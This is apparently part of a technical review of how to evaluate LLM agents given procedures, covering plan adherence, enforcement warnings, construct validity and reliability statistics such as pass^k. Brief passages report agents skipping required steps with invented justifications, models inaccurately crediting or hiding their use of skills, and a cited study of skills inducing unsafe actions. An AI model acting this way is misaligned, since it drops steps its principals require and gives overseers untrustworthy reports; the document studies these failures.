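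Warnings raised accuracy by 1.9 points on average, but only two models improved and the other five got worse. With warnings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 66.4% of the sequence checks instead of 15.3%, but gave far fewer correct answers. It had been getting the right result in its own order, and the interruptions may have used up some of its limited calls. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they can't yet predict when enforcement will help.

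How often an agent repeats a blocked call is a poor measure of whether it has corrected itself. Models repeated the same call after at most 4.1% of warnings for any type of rule, but any different call counted as heeding the warning, even if it was also wrong. Gemma-4-26B committed about 49,000 sequence violations in 360 runs, or about 136 per run. One call can break several rules at once, but this model was clearly not correcting itself much after warnings.

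Training had a larger effect. Elkoussy and Perez trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 300 short procedures, with the compliance score as half of the reward. On the full benchmark, its correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. A quarter of the reward was for correct answers, so better compliance may not fully explain why they increased.

### Plans the agents wrote themselves

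An evaluator can apply the same kind of check to a plan the agent wrote itself. Oota and colleagues had agents state a plan, then kept that plan in the agents' instructions as they worked, but the harness left them free to ignore it. They tested three models, with three runs per task, and measured how often the agent kept the structure of its plan. A program matched each step of the plan to the agent's actions and counted the structure as kept only if every step it could check occurred in the stated order. The agent could take other actions between steps.

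| Runs that kept the plan's structure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, web tasks (1,341) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| WebArena, web tasks (204) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding (500) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks (134) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |

Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept between 36.5% and 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, between 4.8% and 21.4% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable, because missing one step is enough to fail. But if Gemma-4-26B had kept every step with the same probability, its 49.6% on the shorter plans would imply about 36% on plans with six or seven steps. It kept 4.8% of them, so the extra steps alone don't explain the drop. Many of the longer plans split the task into subgoals, which agents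 seldom kept.

These percentages are only as accurate as the matching, which is hard even for people. Two annotators who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each annotator about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. I trust the broad finding that agents often depart from their plans, but not a difference of a few percentage points between models.

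A second measure is the share of planned steps that the agent completed. Oota and colleagues report it for harnesses that carry out the plan step by step, with a limit of 24 actions in the environment. On ALFWorld, agents with a fixed plan completed 86% to 93% of the planned steps and finished the whole plan on 54% to 73% of tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, models did not solve more issues when they completed more of their planned steps. Using plans with subgoals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 16% of its steps and Qwen3.6-35B completed 27%, in one run per task. Yet both models had their best success rates with these plans, at 44.2% and 33.0%. When the harness let them revise the plan after each step, they completed 100% of their steps but solved only 39.5% and 23.9% of the issues. Completion probably reached 100% because the models could drop steps from the plan instead of completing them.

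Including an agent's own plan in its instructions hardly changed its success. Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the difference from the same agent without a stated plan ranged from −2.4 to +4.4 points. Because the agents so often departed from their plans, these small differences are weak evidence of how good the plans were.

Forcing the agent to follow its plan had larger effects. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 48.0% to 91.8% with a harness that tries about three candidate plans and keeps the best result. Three ordinary runs with the same selection method reached only 52.6%, so extra attempts explain little of that gain. On SWE-bench Verified, however, three ordinary runs did slightly better than this harness (41.0% against 40.0%). The harnesses that enforce plans also call the model more often and organise its work differently, so even the ALFWorld gain doesn't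 isolate the effect of following a plan.

### Leaving a plan for a good reason

One ALFWorld plan has the agent find a pillow, put it on the sofa, look for a second pillow and put that on the sofa too. In the recorded run, both pillows were on the same armchair. An agent that has already seen the second pillow can sensibly skip looking for it, but a check that requires every step can't distinguish a sensible omission from a forgotten step.

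Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, try to make the distinction using language models as judges. In their Goal-Plan-Action framework, one judge assesses whether the plan suits the goal and, if the agent replans, whether the new plan deals with whatever prompted the change. Another assesses whether the actions follow the most recent plan, and is told to excuse departures that the agent explicitly justifies. If an agent has told John Smith to turn off airplane mode and then writes that it will check the SIM card because there is still no signal, this judge should not count the extra step as a failure.

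The adherence judge's scores had a correlation of 0.917 with human scores on 59 test runs of a research agent. The judge caught 58 of the 65 errors that annotators had classed as failures to follow the plan. It also gave that label to 53 other items. The published accuracy rate implies that these were real errors, but that the annotators had classed them as something else, such as a wrong choice of tool.

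Judging the plans themselves was harder. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.672 with human scores, and it identified 10 of 14 errors. This matters because checking that the agent announced a change of plan doesn't show whether the new plan was sensible. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) also tests whether replanning brings the plan closer to one written by a person, and whether the agent then succeeds more often. Success is the more useful test when several plans could work.

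An agent can also easily produce a reason for skipping a step. The agent at the refund desk could skip the identity check and write that the customer sounds genuine. That might be reasonable if the check were only the agent's own idea, but the agent has no authority to drop a step that the shop requires. Fixed rules are better for required steps. They are worse when an empty search result makes the next branch pointless, because they can't adapt, which Elkoussy and Perez list as a limitation of their method.

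### Stated plans in unguided runs

The shop's two agents both went from 40% to 70%, but they would be easier to tell apart if each had to state its plan before every unguided run. The uninformed agent would write that it can pay up to $250 without approval, and then do so. It would be following its plan, and the plan would show which fact it lacked. The disorderly agent might list the steps in the wrong sequence and follow them, which is a planning failure. Or it might list them correctly but pay before looking up the order, which means it had an adequate plan and didn't follow it. The two-factor model does not treat that last failure separately, and the success rate is the same in all three cases.

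In guided runs, the same check can show whether a gain was small because the agent ignored the procedure. That was one of the possible explanations for the result on the Apple puzzles.

Asking the agent for a plan can change the result, though, as it did in the table-question experiment. An evaluator would need to keep some unguided runs in which the agent isn't asked for one to measure this effect.

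The evaluator must also judge whether the stated plan was adequate. Oota and colleagues had a model rate plans for ALFWorld from 0 to 3, and the ratings correlated with success at 0.18 at most. In the harness that let DeepSeek-V4-Flash ignore its plans, the plans averaged 2.84 and it completed 48% of the tasks. A record of whether the agent followed its plan can therefore identify runs in which it abandoned the plan, but for the remaining failures the evaluator needs a better test of the plan than a model's rating of the text.

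## Which conclusions follow, and which extra conditions they need

Treating a guidance gain as a measure of planning requires five assumptions, each of which failed in at least one of the experiments described so far. Extra test conditions can fix most of these problems. The conditions an experiment needs depend on what it already holds constant.

| Experiment | What the agent received | What the comparison took away | What the researchers scored | What the design separates |
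|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, software repair | A four-phase plan | The plan, one phase or the usual order | Tests passed, phases and their order | A written plan from a learned one, in part |
| Li and colleagues, professional tasks | Steps, facts and scripts in one folder | The folder | Tests passed | The folder's effect, but not steps from facts |
| Barres and colleagues, phone support | A manual and the correct tool calls | The tool calls | The phone's final state | Carrying out a known repair from finding it |
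| SciTaRC, table questions | An expert's plan | That plan, leaving none or the model's own | The answer | A better plan from any written plan |
| Shojaee and colleagues, puzzles | The rules and an algorithm | The algorithm | The list of moves | Little, if the model already knew the algorithm |
| Sinha and colleagues, running totals | The plan and the facts | Nothing | Each total | Execution from planning and knowledge |
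| *One Step at a Time*, business procedures | The whole procedure | The view of later steps | The answer and the share of expected tools called | Reconstructing a procedure from carrying out its steps |
| Elkoussy and Perez, arithmetic procedures | The procedure and warnings | The warnings | The answer and rules about tool calls | Compliance from correctness |
| Oota and colleagues, agents' own plans | The agent's own plan | The plan, or the freedom to ignore it | Success and adherence to the plan | Having a plan from following it |

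None of these designs varies a procedure's steps separately from its facts, although the puzzles and table questions involve few hidden facts.

### The inference as an argument

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal methods for assessing it to psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things like personality that they could not verify directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes three influential accounts of it. The most useful one here defines validity by the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation. By this standard, the same 30-point gain can be good evidence that a document helps but poor evidence that an agent plans badly.

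The argument from the gain to planning ability has five premises:

1. The unguided agent has no procedure.
2. The document supplies only steps.
3. The guided agent uses the document.
4. Execution is equally hard in both conditions.
5. The score reflects how the agent reached its result.

If all five conditions hold, the extra successes in the guided runs come from tasks where the agent could carry out the right steps but had failed to work them out. Dividing the unguided success rate by the guided one then estimates how often the agent planned adequately.

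Failures of different premises can bias this estimate in opposite directions. An agent looks like a better planner than it is if it has already learned a procedure or ignores the document, and like a worse one if it lacks a fact. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls outside influences on a score "construct irrelevance" and notes that they are hard to detect because they may raise or lower it. The errors from two failed premises could even cancel out, so a plausible estimate doesn't show that the premises hold.

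### Tasks without a learned procedure

Devstral-small had a procedure even in its unguided runs, since it went through most of the usual phases of bug fixing without being told to. An agent can also find a procedure during the run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had coding agents solve scientific tasks with published specialist models, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. In the condition with the least information, the prompt contained only the task, but the agent's working environment held the specialist models, each with a short file linking to its paper and code. Across all conditions, agents opened links for the right model in 28% of the redshift runs and 38% of the RNA-folding runs. An agent that reads a method in a paper is no longer planning from scratch, even if the prompt contained no procedure.

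The solution is to use tasks for which the agent hasn't learned a procedure and can't look one up. *Absurd World* (2026) does this on a small scale, with fully specified tasks whose rules contradict what models have learned about the subject. Choosing an obscure project isn't enough, because the agent can still apply a familiar sequence of steps to it. A task is more informative if those steps fail. In software repair, for example, a bug might occur only on hardware the agent can't access, so the agent can't reproduce it and has to find another way to check its patch.

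Unfamiliar tasks may also be harder to execute, as SWE-bench Pro was. The evaluator therefore needs to test the guided condition on the same tasks, instead of comparing unguided scores on unfamiliar tasks with guided scores on familiar ones.

### Facts without the steps

The earthquake Skill in SkillsBench named the map projection that the grader required, so its effect doesn't show whether giving an agent steps to follow helps. In a similar case, *HexaShell* (2026) tested agents that write code to control robots, with and without a skill, and concluded that the agents had lacked a fact about the task, which the skill supplied in a few lines. In five of the episodes it examined, the agent without the skill used up its remaining steps on a repair that the skill rules out, such as turning a nut back and forth.

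Adding a condition that supplies only the facts would fix this problem. For the refund desk, it would state the $100 limit and the exception for damaged goods, in no particular order, and leave out the numbered steps. Comparing the agent's results in this condition with its results under the full procedure would then show what the steps add when the agent already knows the facts.

Separating facts from steps takes some judgement because a sentence can be both. Two of the facts in *HexaShell* are about the order of steps, for instance that the robot should do dry runs to decide how to carry toast before it grasps the first slice. "The shop requires an identity check" is also both a fact and a step. A workable rule is to count a sentence as a fact if the agent could not have inferred it from the task and its tools. By this rule, the identity check is a fact, but looking up the order before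 deciding on the refund is a step. The evaluator should sort the sentences before seeing any results, because otherwise the sorting could favour one explanation.

Wiedmann and colleagues came close to a facts-only condition by adding information in stages. They first named the right specialist model, then explained how to load and call it, and finally gave a full recipe for the task. A redshift run counted as a failure if its $R^2$ was 0.25 or lower, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0. Among completed runs, 89% to 92% failed with no extra information, depending on the time limit. The failure rate was about 84% when the agent knew the model's name, 66% to 76% when it also knew how to load and call it, and zero when it had the full recipe.

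These agents evidently needed more than a tool's name and instructions for using it. But the recipe presumably included both the order of the steps and details of how to prepare the images, which is the hard part of this task. Testing the agents with those details but not the order would have shown which of the two they lacked.

### A procedure with one step changed

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite opened no Skill in more than half of its guided runs, so its small gain is weak evidence of how well it plans. Making agents open the document only partly solves this problem. When *OpenSkillEval* (2026) had agents use their skills explicitly, the share that read them rose to 94%, but the agents still acted partly on their own initiative.

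Asking the agent whether it used the document doesn't reliably show whether it did, either. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* recorded each model's answer to a problem, asked whether it had used the skill it was given, and compared its reply with how the answer changed when the skill was absent. Some models changed their answers because of a skill without mentioning it, while others credited a skill that had made no difference.

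A better test changes one step so that an agent following the document acts visibly differently from one following its habits, but lets both reach a sensible result. The refund procedure has the agent verify the customer and then look up the order, which is probably what most agents would do by default. The altered version has the agent look up the order first and then verify the customer by asking what they bought, as a real shop could do. The refund still comes after both steps, so an agent that verifies the customer first can also handle the refund correctly.

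Suppose the shop runs 100 requests under each version:

| Condition | Looked up the order first | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 10 | 40 |
| Original procedure | 4 | 70 |
| Altered procedure | 64 | 69 |

The two procedures have nearly the same success rates, but the sequence of calls shows that the text changed what the agent did. These are the right two conditions to compare because both procedures supply the same facts in nearly the same amount of text. The share of requests in which the agent looked up the order first rose by 60 percentage points, so the wording of this step had a large effect. The agent followed the new sequence in 64 requests and did not in the other 36. If it had followed the new sequence in only 6, it would have been ignoring this part of the document, and the 30-point gain would have to come from another part, such as the $100 limit.

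If success had fallen to 55, the shop would need to know which requests had failed and which order the agent had followed in each. Failures would suggest that the new order is harder to carry out if the agent had adopted it, or that the conflict disrupted the run if the agent had kept the old one. The shop should compare each request's result with its result under the original procedure, because the agent may have adopted the new order mostly on easy requests.

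The result applies only to the step that changed. An agent might follow an altered second step and forget the last one, so the evaluator should alter steps at several places in the document, preferably one at a time. The test may overstate how closely the agent follows the other steps if the altered instruction attracts more attention because it is unusual, or understate it if the instruction conflicts with a strong habit.

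The reordered plan in the software-repair study, which put patching before reproduction, was a test of this kind. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), another version of that study, reports that in the issues Devstral-small resolved under this plan, its average order score was 0.75 and it covered 99% of the phases. An agent that kept to the old order out of habit would get the same scores, because it would still begin three of the four phases in the right relative order, which gives an order score of exactly 3/4.

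The same test can't show whether DeepSeek-V3 was following the new plan. The model often went straight from navigating to patching, as that plan required, but it also did this when it had no plan. An agent that skips reproduction altogether goes through the remaining three phases in the same order under either plan. An altered step has to differ from what the particular model usually does without a plan, so the evaluator should look at the unguided runs before choosing it.

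The order score can also mislead because of how the researchers' program labels tests. It counts a new test as reproduction if the agent writes it before changing the code, and as validation if the agent writes it afterwards. Unless they adjusted this rule for the reordered plan, the program would label an obedient agent's late reproduction test as validation. That agent would also get an order score of 3/4, but it would cover only 3/4 of the phases. Devstral-small's near-complete coverage still suggests that it was following habit, but the order score alone could not have shown this. This problem would not arise at the refund desk, because the two calls have different names whatever their order.

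### Instructions against habits

Larger studies have measured how often models follow instructions that go against their training, though mostly in single answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has 1,012 questions in Chinese and English, with instructions such as writing code without comments or giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Scores on the English questions ranged from 75.7 out of 100 for OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort to 30.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

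The results also varied greatly with the habit in question:

| English questions | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.2 | 93.9 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6 | 86.0 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 30.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.0 | 0.0 | 34.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 usually left out the comments when told to, so its score of zero for giving deliberately wrong answers doesn't reflect a general inability to follow unusual instructions. It may have learned not to give false answers, which is usually a good habit. The altered step should therefore stay sensible. One condition in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* changes a logic skill so that it permits applying a rule backwards, which leads to a wrong answer. A model that refuses to apply the rule that way may have read the skill carefully and rejected it for good reason.

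It is unclear whether reasoning makes models better at following instructions. In *Inverse IFEval*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 and the non-reasoning version scored 40.3. But *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that reasoning models often fall back on conventional reasoning when a user's instructions are unusual, as in modified versions of familiar puzzles. Perhaps reasoning helps a model detect an unusual formatting rule, but also makes it more likely to turn a modified puzzle back into the standard one.

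In *Harness-IF*, coding agents followed rules that went against their defaults less accurately than other rules. But some coding agents have rewritten working code to match an outdated instruction file. An agent that obeys one kind of instruction may not obey another, so evaluators need to run the altered-procedure test on the procedure that produced the gain.

### Text of equal length

In two of the comparisons, execution was harder in one condition than in the other. Models answered table questions less accurately when they wrote a plan and then followed it, and an agent given the correct tool calls could skip part of its conversation with a phone customer. Prompt length also differs between conditions in almost every comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a skill also shortens the prompt, so the evaluator has changed two things at once.

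The skills in Huang's experiment raised the average input from 287 tokens to 1,293. To control for the added text, Huang matched each skill with an irrelevant guide to setting up office supplies, which had the same layout and a length within 1% of the skill's. Huang calls the guide a control and "not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can also change what a model does. If a model does better with a document than with irrelevant text, but no better than with the task alone, the irrelevant text may have made it do worse. The evaluator therefore also needs to keep the condition with no added text.

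Two documents of the same length can still differ in how easy they are to use. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares skills rewritten at different levels of detail, but acknowledges that emphasis, wording and the number of checklists may have changed too. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) tests the form of the text directly by giving agents the same earlier experience either as workflows or as a condensed skill.

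Length matching also can't correct for help with the task itself. If the guided agent receives a ready-made script, the unguided agent should have the same script among its tools, with a plain description of what it does. Otherwise, the measured effect of the plan will include the effect of the script.

### The record behind the score

When agents vetted new business customers, many of the correct answers came from agents that had skipped most of the prescribed tools, so the success rate was a poor measure of how they reached their results. Scoring the trajectory would measure this directly, and the evaluator should do it both with and without the procedure.

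*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares the trajectories of the same agent on the same task with and without a skill. This comparison can show whether the skill changed how the agent searched for files, chose a patch, checked it or finished the job, which a difference in pass rates doesn't show. It can also reveal side effects, such as ideas from the skill appearing in parts of the work where they don't belong.

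An evaluator who records only task success can miss side effects, some of which matter more than the success rate. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) removed either the procedure or the description from otherwise identical skills and measured how often agents did something unsafe. Agents acted unsafely more often with only the procedure than with only the description, by 11.4, 18.8 and 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. The two versions also differed in length, so the procedure may not account for the whole difference.

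If the unguided agent skips an identity check that nobody told it about, it hasn't disobeyed an instruction. To compare planning fairly, the evaluator should score the requirements that follow from the task itself, such as looking up the order before deciding on the refund, and include the shop's own rules only if both agents know them.

### Five conditions on 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs one agent on the same 100 tasks in five conditions. In one condition, the agent gets a step-order version of the procedure, which lists the steps but leaves out every threshold and exception.

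| Condition | Successes | Compared with no procedure | Compared with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 40 | – | +2 |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | 38 | −2 | – |
| Step order only | 45 | +5 | +7 |
| Facts only | 62 | +22 | +24 |
| Full procedure | 70 | +30 | +32 |

The 30-point difference in success between the full procedure and no procedure measures the document's practical value to the firm. The irrelevant text lowered success by 2 points, which is small enough to be chance, so extra reading probably didn't cause the gain or hide much of it.

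Facts alone accounted for 22 points of the 30-point gain in success, so most of what the agent lacked was information, and the full gain doesn't show that it plans poorly. The 8-point difference between the facts-only condition and the full procedure is the best evidence about its planning, because the agent knows the same facts in both. Using the facts-only success rate as the baseline raises the estimated share of tasks on which it planned adequately from 57% (40/70) to 89% (62/70). The second estimate still depends on the other premises, but not on the assumption that the document supplies only steps.

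The separate effects of the facts and the steps, 22 and 5 points, add up to 27 and not 30. The remainder is the interaction between them:

$$70 - 62 - 45 + 40 = 3$$

The simplest explanation is that the agent failed 22 tasks because it lacked a fact, 5 because it put the steps in the wrong order, and 3 for both reasons. Supplying only the facts fixes the 22, and supplying only the step order fixes the 5, but the last 3 need both. Supplying the order therefore raises the score by 5 points if the agent lacks the facts and by 8 if it has them.

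The separate effects of the parts can also add up to more than the effect of the full procedure. If the list of steps included reading the refund policy before paying, the agent could find the $100 limit itself, and on some tasks either part alone would then be enough. With 55 successes in the step-order condition, the separate effects would be 22 and 15 points, or 37 in total, although the full procedure still added only 30.

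An evaluator who wants the separate gains from the steps and the facts to sum to the total gain can average each one over the two orders of adding them. The steps then get (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5 points and the facts get (22 + 25)/2 = 23.5. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but neither average predicts the gain if the firm supplied only the steps or only the facts.

All of these counts are net, so the procedure could have fixed 34 tasks and made the agent fail 4 that it got right without the procedure. *HexaShell* reports such failures in three cluttered layouts. The robot agent with the toast skill carried each slice with one arm and lost one. Without the skill, the agent succeeded by passing the slices between its arms, which the skill advises against. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore supports reporting gains, losses and remaining failures separately.

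Interactions can be large enough to reverse an effect. In the redshift task, Wiedmann and colleagues compared agents given no extra information with agents given the model's name and instructions for calling it. The better-informed agents had a lower average $R^2$ with five minutes per run (−0.61 against −0.43) but a higher one with twenty minutes (−0.38 against −0.71). These averages cover only completed runs, so differences in which runs were completed may explain part of the change. Still, an evaluator who tested only one time limit could have concluded that the information helps or that it harms, depending on the limit chosen.

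### Whether the result measures planning

Even if all five premises hold, the 89% comes from one set of tasks. One way to check it is to compare it with scores from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores measuring the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity).

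If the guidance ratio measures planning, models with high ratios should also do well on direct tests of planning, such as those Sun and colleagues built. The ratio also should not depend much on how well a model reads code, though it seemed to in *FlowBench*. None of the experiments in the first table tests whether guidance ratios agree with other measures of planning across many models.

A single number may also not be enough to describe an agent's planning ability. If planning requires two separate abilities, as Huang and colleagues found, two agents could have the same guidance ratio for different reasons. One might misjudge which actions are possible now, while the other might be unable to tell whether a goal is reachable. A document that lists the permitted actions would help the first agent much more.

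Tests can also leave out part of what they are supposed to measure, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls construct underrepresentation. For example, table questions never require an agent to change its plan, so they don't test whether it can.

### Agents that plan while they act

A deeper objection is that planning and execution can't be separated in an agent. Most agents choose each action only after seeing the last result, so they never have a complete plan before they start to act. When an agent searches for an order by email address, finds nothing and tries the customer's surname, it is hard to say whether it is executing the step "look up the order" or making a new plan.

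Planning and execution can be separated at a stated level of detail. At the level of the refund procedure, "look up the order" is one step. Choosing to do it before paying the refund is planning, and everything the agent does to find the order, including searching by surname, is execution. At the level of database queries, choosing whether to search by email address or surname is planning, and writing a valid query is execution. Both descriptions are accurate, but an evaluator who switches between them can blame the same failure on either planning or execution.

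A level is useful if people can apply it consistently. Liu and colleagues had two annotators label 320 actions by phase without seeing the program's labels. The annotators and the program agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.99). For software repair, it therefore makes sense to distinguish leaving out validation, which is a planning failure at that level, from validating a patch with a useless test, which is an execution failure. Matching actions to the detailed plans that agents wrote for household tasks was much less reliable, so claims about planning at that level deserve less trust.

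Before comparing agents, an evaluator has to decide how to classify errors in checking conditions. *One Step at a Time* cites an earlier benchmark, AgentIF, in which many failures on conditional instructions came from checking the condition wrongly rather than from the action that followed. If an agent reads a $150 refund as $15 and pays it without approval, it has chosen the wrong branch because it misread a number. The evaluator could count this as a planning error or an execution error, or put it in a separate category.

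The objection still partly holds at a fixed level, because execution errors change later planning problems. An agent that refunds the wrong order has to work out how to reverse the payment, which a more careful agent never has to do. Its later planning failures are partly due to poor execution, so multiplying separate probabilities for planning and execution misrepresents the run. To measure planning, the evaluator can start the agent from a correct intermediate state and ask only for the next step, much as Pushkin and Abbé did with single moves in Checker Jumping. This tests how well the agent chooses a step from a correct state, but not how well it recovers from errors.

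## What a guided score says about reliability in use

A firm deciding whether to use a guided agent needs to know more than how much the procedure helps. It can't tell from a success rate of 70% whether the agent will handle the same request the same way tomorrow, or what it will do when the procedure doesn't fit. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable system behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it fails. They tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than average success.

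### Two agents that average 70%

Suppose the shop tests two guided agents that each average a 70% success rate. One is erratic and has a 70% chance of success on every request. The other is selective and always succeeds on 70% of the requests but always fails on the rest. The measure pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed, distinguishes them. For four runs, the erratic agent scores $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, while the selective agent scores $0.7 \times 1^4 + 0.3 \times 0^4 = 0.7$.

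| | Erratic agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| pass^4 | 24% | 70% |
| At least one success in four runs | 99% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on one task. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, so the score is only meaningful alongside the success rate.

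The selective agent is more useful if the shop can recognise the requests it fails, because staff can handle those. The erratic agent would be better if the shop could catch a wrong result before any money moved, because a few more attempts would nearly always produce a right one.

Evaluators estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

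$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With six successes in eight runs, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%. With few runs, this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. Raising an agent's average over all tasks to the fourth power is worse, because that works only if every task is equally hard. For the selective agent, it would give 24% instead of 70%.

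### An external guide for customer service

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports pass^4 for a GPT 5.4 agent on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The PolicyGuide system turns each written policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a second instance of GPT 5.4, the verifier, works out how far each request has progressed through the graph and tells the agent what to do next. If the agent attempts a database change too early, the harness removes the call and the verifier sends a correction.

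| Domain (tasks) | Average success, without and with the guide | pass^4, without and with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% → 77.5% | 0.46 → 0.62 |
| Retail (114) | 80.0% → 80.9% | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Telecom (114) | 38.4% → 86.6% | 0.19 → 0.61 |
| Mean of the three | 60.8% → 81.7% | 0.42 → 0.62 |

With the guide, the agent failed fewer runs in telecom than in retail, so its average score was higher in telecom. But pass^4 was the same in both, because 44 of the 114 tasks in each had at least one failed run.

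The telecom baseline of 38.4% is oddly low for a benchmark on which the best models now score 99%. Using GPT-4.1 as the customer may explain part of this, since another model's telecom score differed by 27 points depending on which model played the customer. The large telecom gain may not hold for an agent with a higher baseline, which has less room to improve.

### What the "unguided" agent already had

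The baseline that Kang and colleagues call unguided presumably had a procedure. Agents in τ²-bench normally work under a written policy for their domain, and Barres and colleagues write that the troubleshooting policies often set out step-by-step procedures. The comparison is therefore probably between an agent with the text of a procedure and one that also has an active guide.

Kang and colleagues also tested two other versions of the system, which help explain the gain. One removed the verifier and put the graph in the agent's own instructions. The other kept the verifier but gave it the policy text instead of the graph. This comparison used 40 retail tasks and 40 telecom tasks.

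| pass^4 | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's instructions | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with the policy text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Verifier with the graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

In telecom, the graph alone added 7.5 points and the verifier alone added 10, but together they added 42.5. The other 25 points came from combining them, so the result describes the whole system and doesn't show that GPT 5.4 follows procedures reliably. The verifier also gives the agent the exact identifiers and amounts for each database change, so it does some of the execution as well as the planning. This help costs between $0.34 and $0.56 per task and makes conversations take more than five times as long.

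These scores depend on outcomes. To check the agents' procedure as well, two of the researchers independently wrote rules for the telecom tasks, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to repair it, and then reconciled their versions.

| Telecom, 160 runs each | Successful | Successful and followed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 |
| Graph in the agent's instructions | 78 | 63 |
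| Verifier with the graph | 142 | 90 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that access to the workflow alone does not ensure reliable execution. That is right for outcomes, but putting the graph in the agent's instructions more than doubled the number of successful runs that followed every rule. The success rate doesn't reflect this change, which a firm that has to document each step would value. Even with the full system, 52 of the 142 successful runs broke at least one rule.

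### Paired tests on the same tasks

Because both agents attempted the same 278 tasks, Kang and colleagues could compare them task by task. They counted a task as passed only if all four runs succeeded. The published rates and test results imply these totals:

| | Agent alone passed | Agent alone did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided agent passed** | 94 | 77 |
| **Guided agent did not pass** | 19 | 88 |

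McNemar's test ignores the 182 tasks on which the two agents had the same result. If the guide made no difference, each of the other 96 tasks would be as likely to favour one agent as the other, so about 48 would favour the guided agent, give or take 5. In fact, 77 did. With $a$ tasks passed only by the guided agent and $b$ only by the other, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}} = \frac{77-19}{\sqrt{96}} \approx 5.9$$

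Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 million tries. Pairing compares each task with itself, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being much harder than others.

The pooled test does not establish a gain in every domain. In retail, the 95% interval for the change in pass^4 runs from −7.0 to +10.5 points. Kang and colleagues note that only one of the 28 requirements in the retail policy must wait for the outcome of another step, compared with 27 of 50 in telecom. A guide that tracks the agent's position adds little when the order of steps hardly matters.

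### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the guided agent at the refund desk never skips the identity check in 300 independent runs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but no lower rate. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month could still make about 100 of them without the check. When there are no failures in $n$ runs, the bound is approximately $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

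The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. If the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 requests, and the agent always does the same thing on the same request, the shop has really tested only 60 cases. The bound is then about 5%. For situations in between, statisticians use an effective number of runs,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 runs are worth about 100, and the bound is about 3%. A test without failures can't show what $\rho$ is, so the evaluator has to estimate it from tests in which the agent did fail.

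Different tasks can also be related. Barres and colleagues built the telecom tasks by combining faults from 15 groups, so many tasks have a fault in common. An agent that handles all 114 tasks has shown that it can deal with those faults, but this is much weaker evidence that it can deal with a fault outside the 15 groups.

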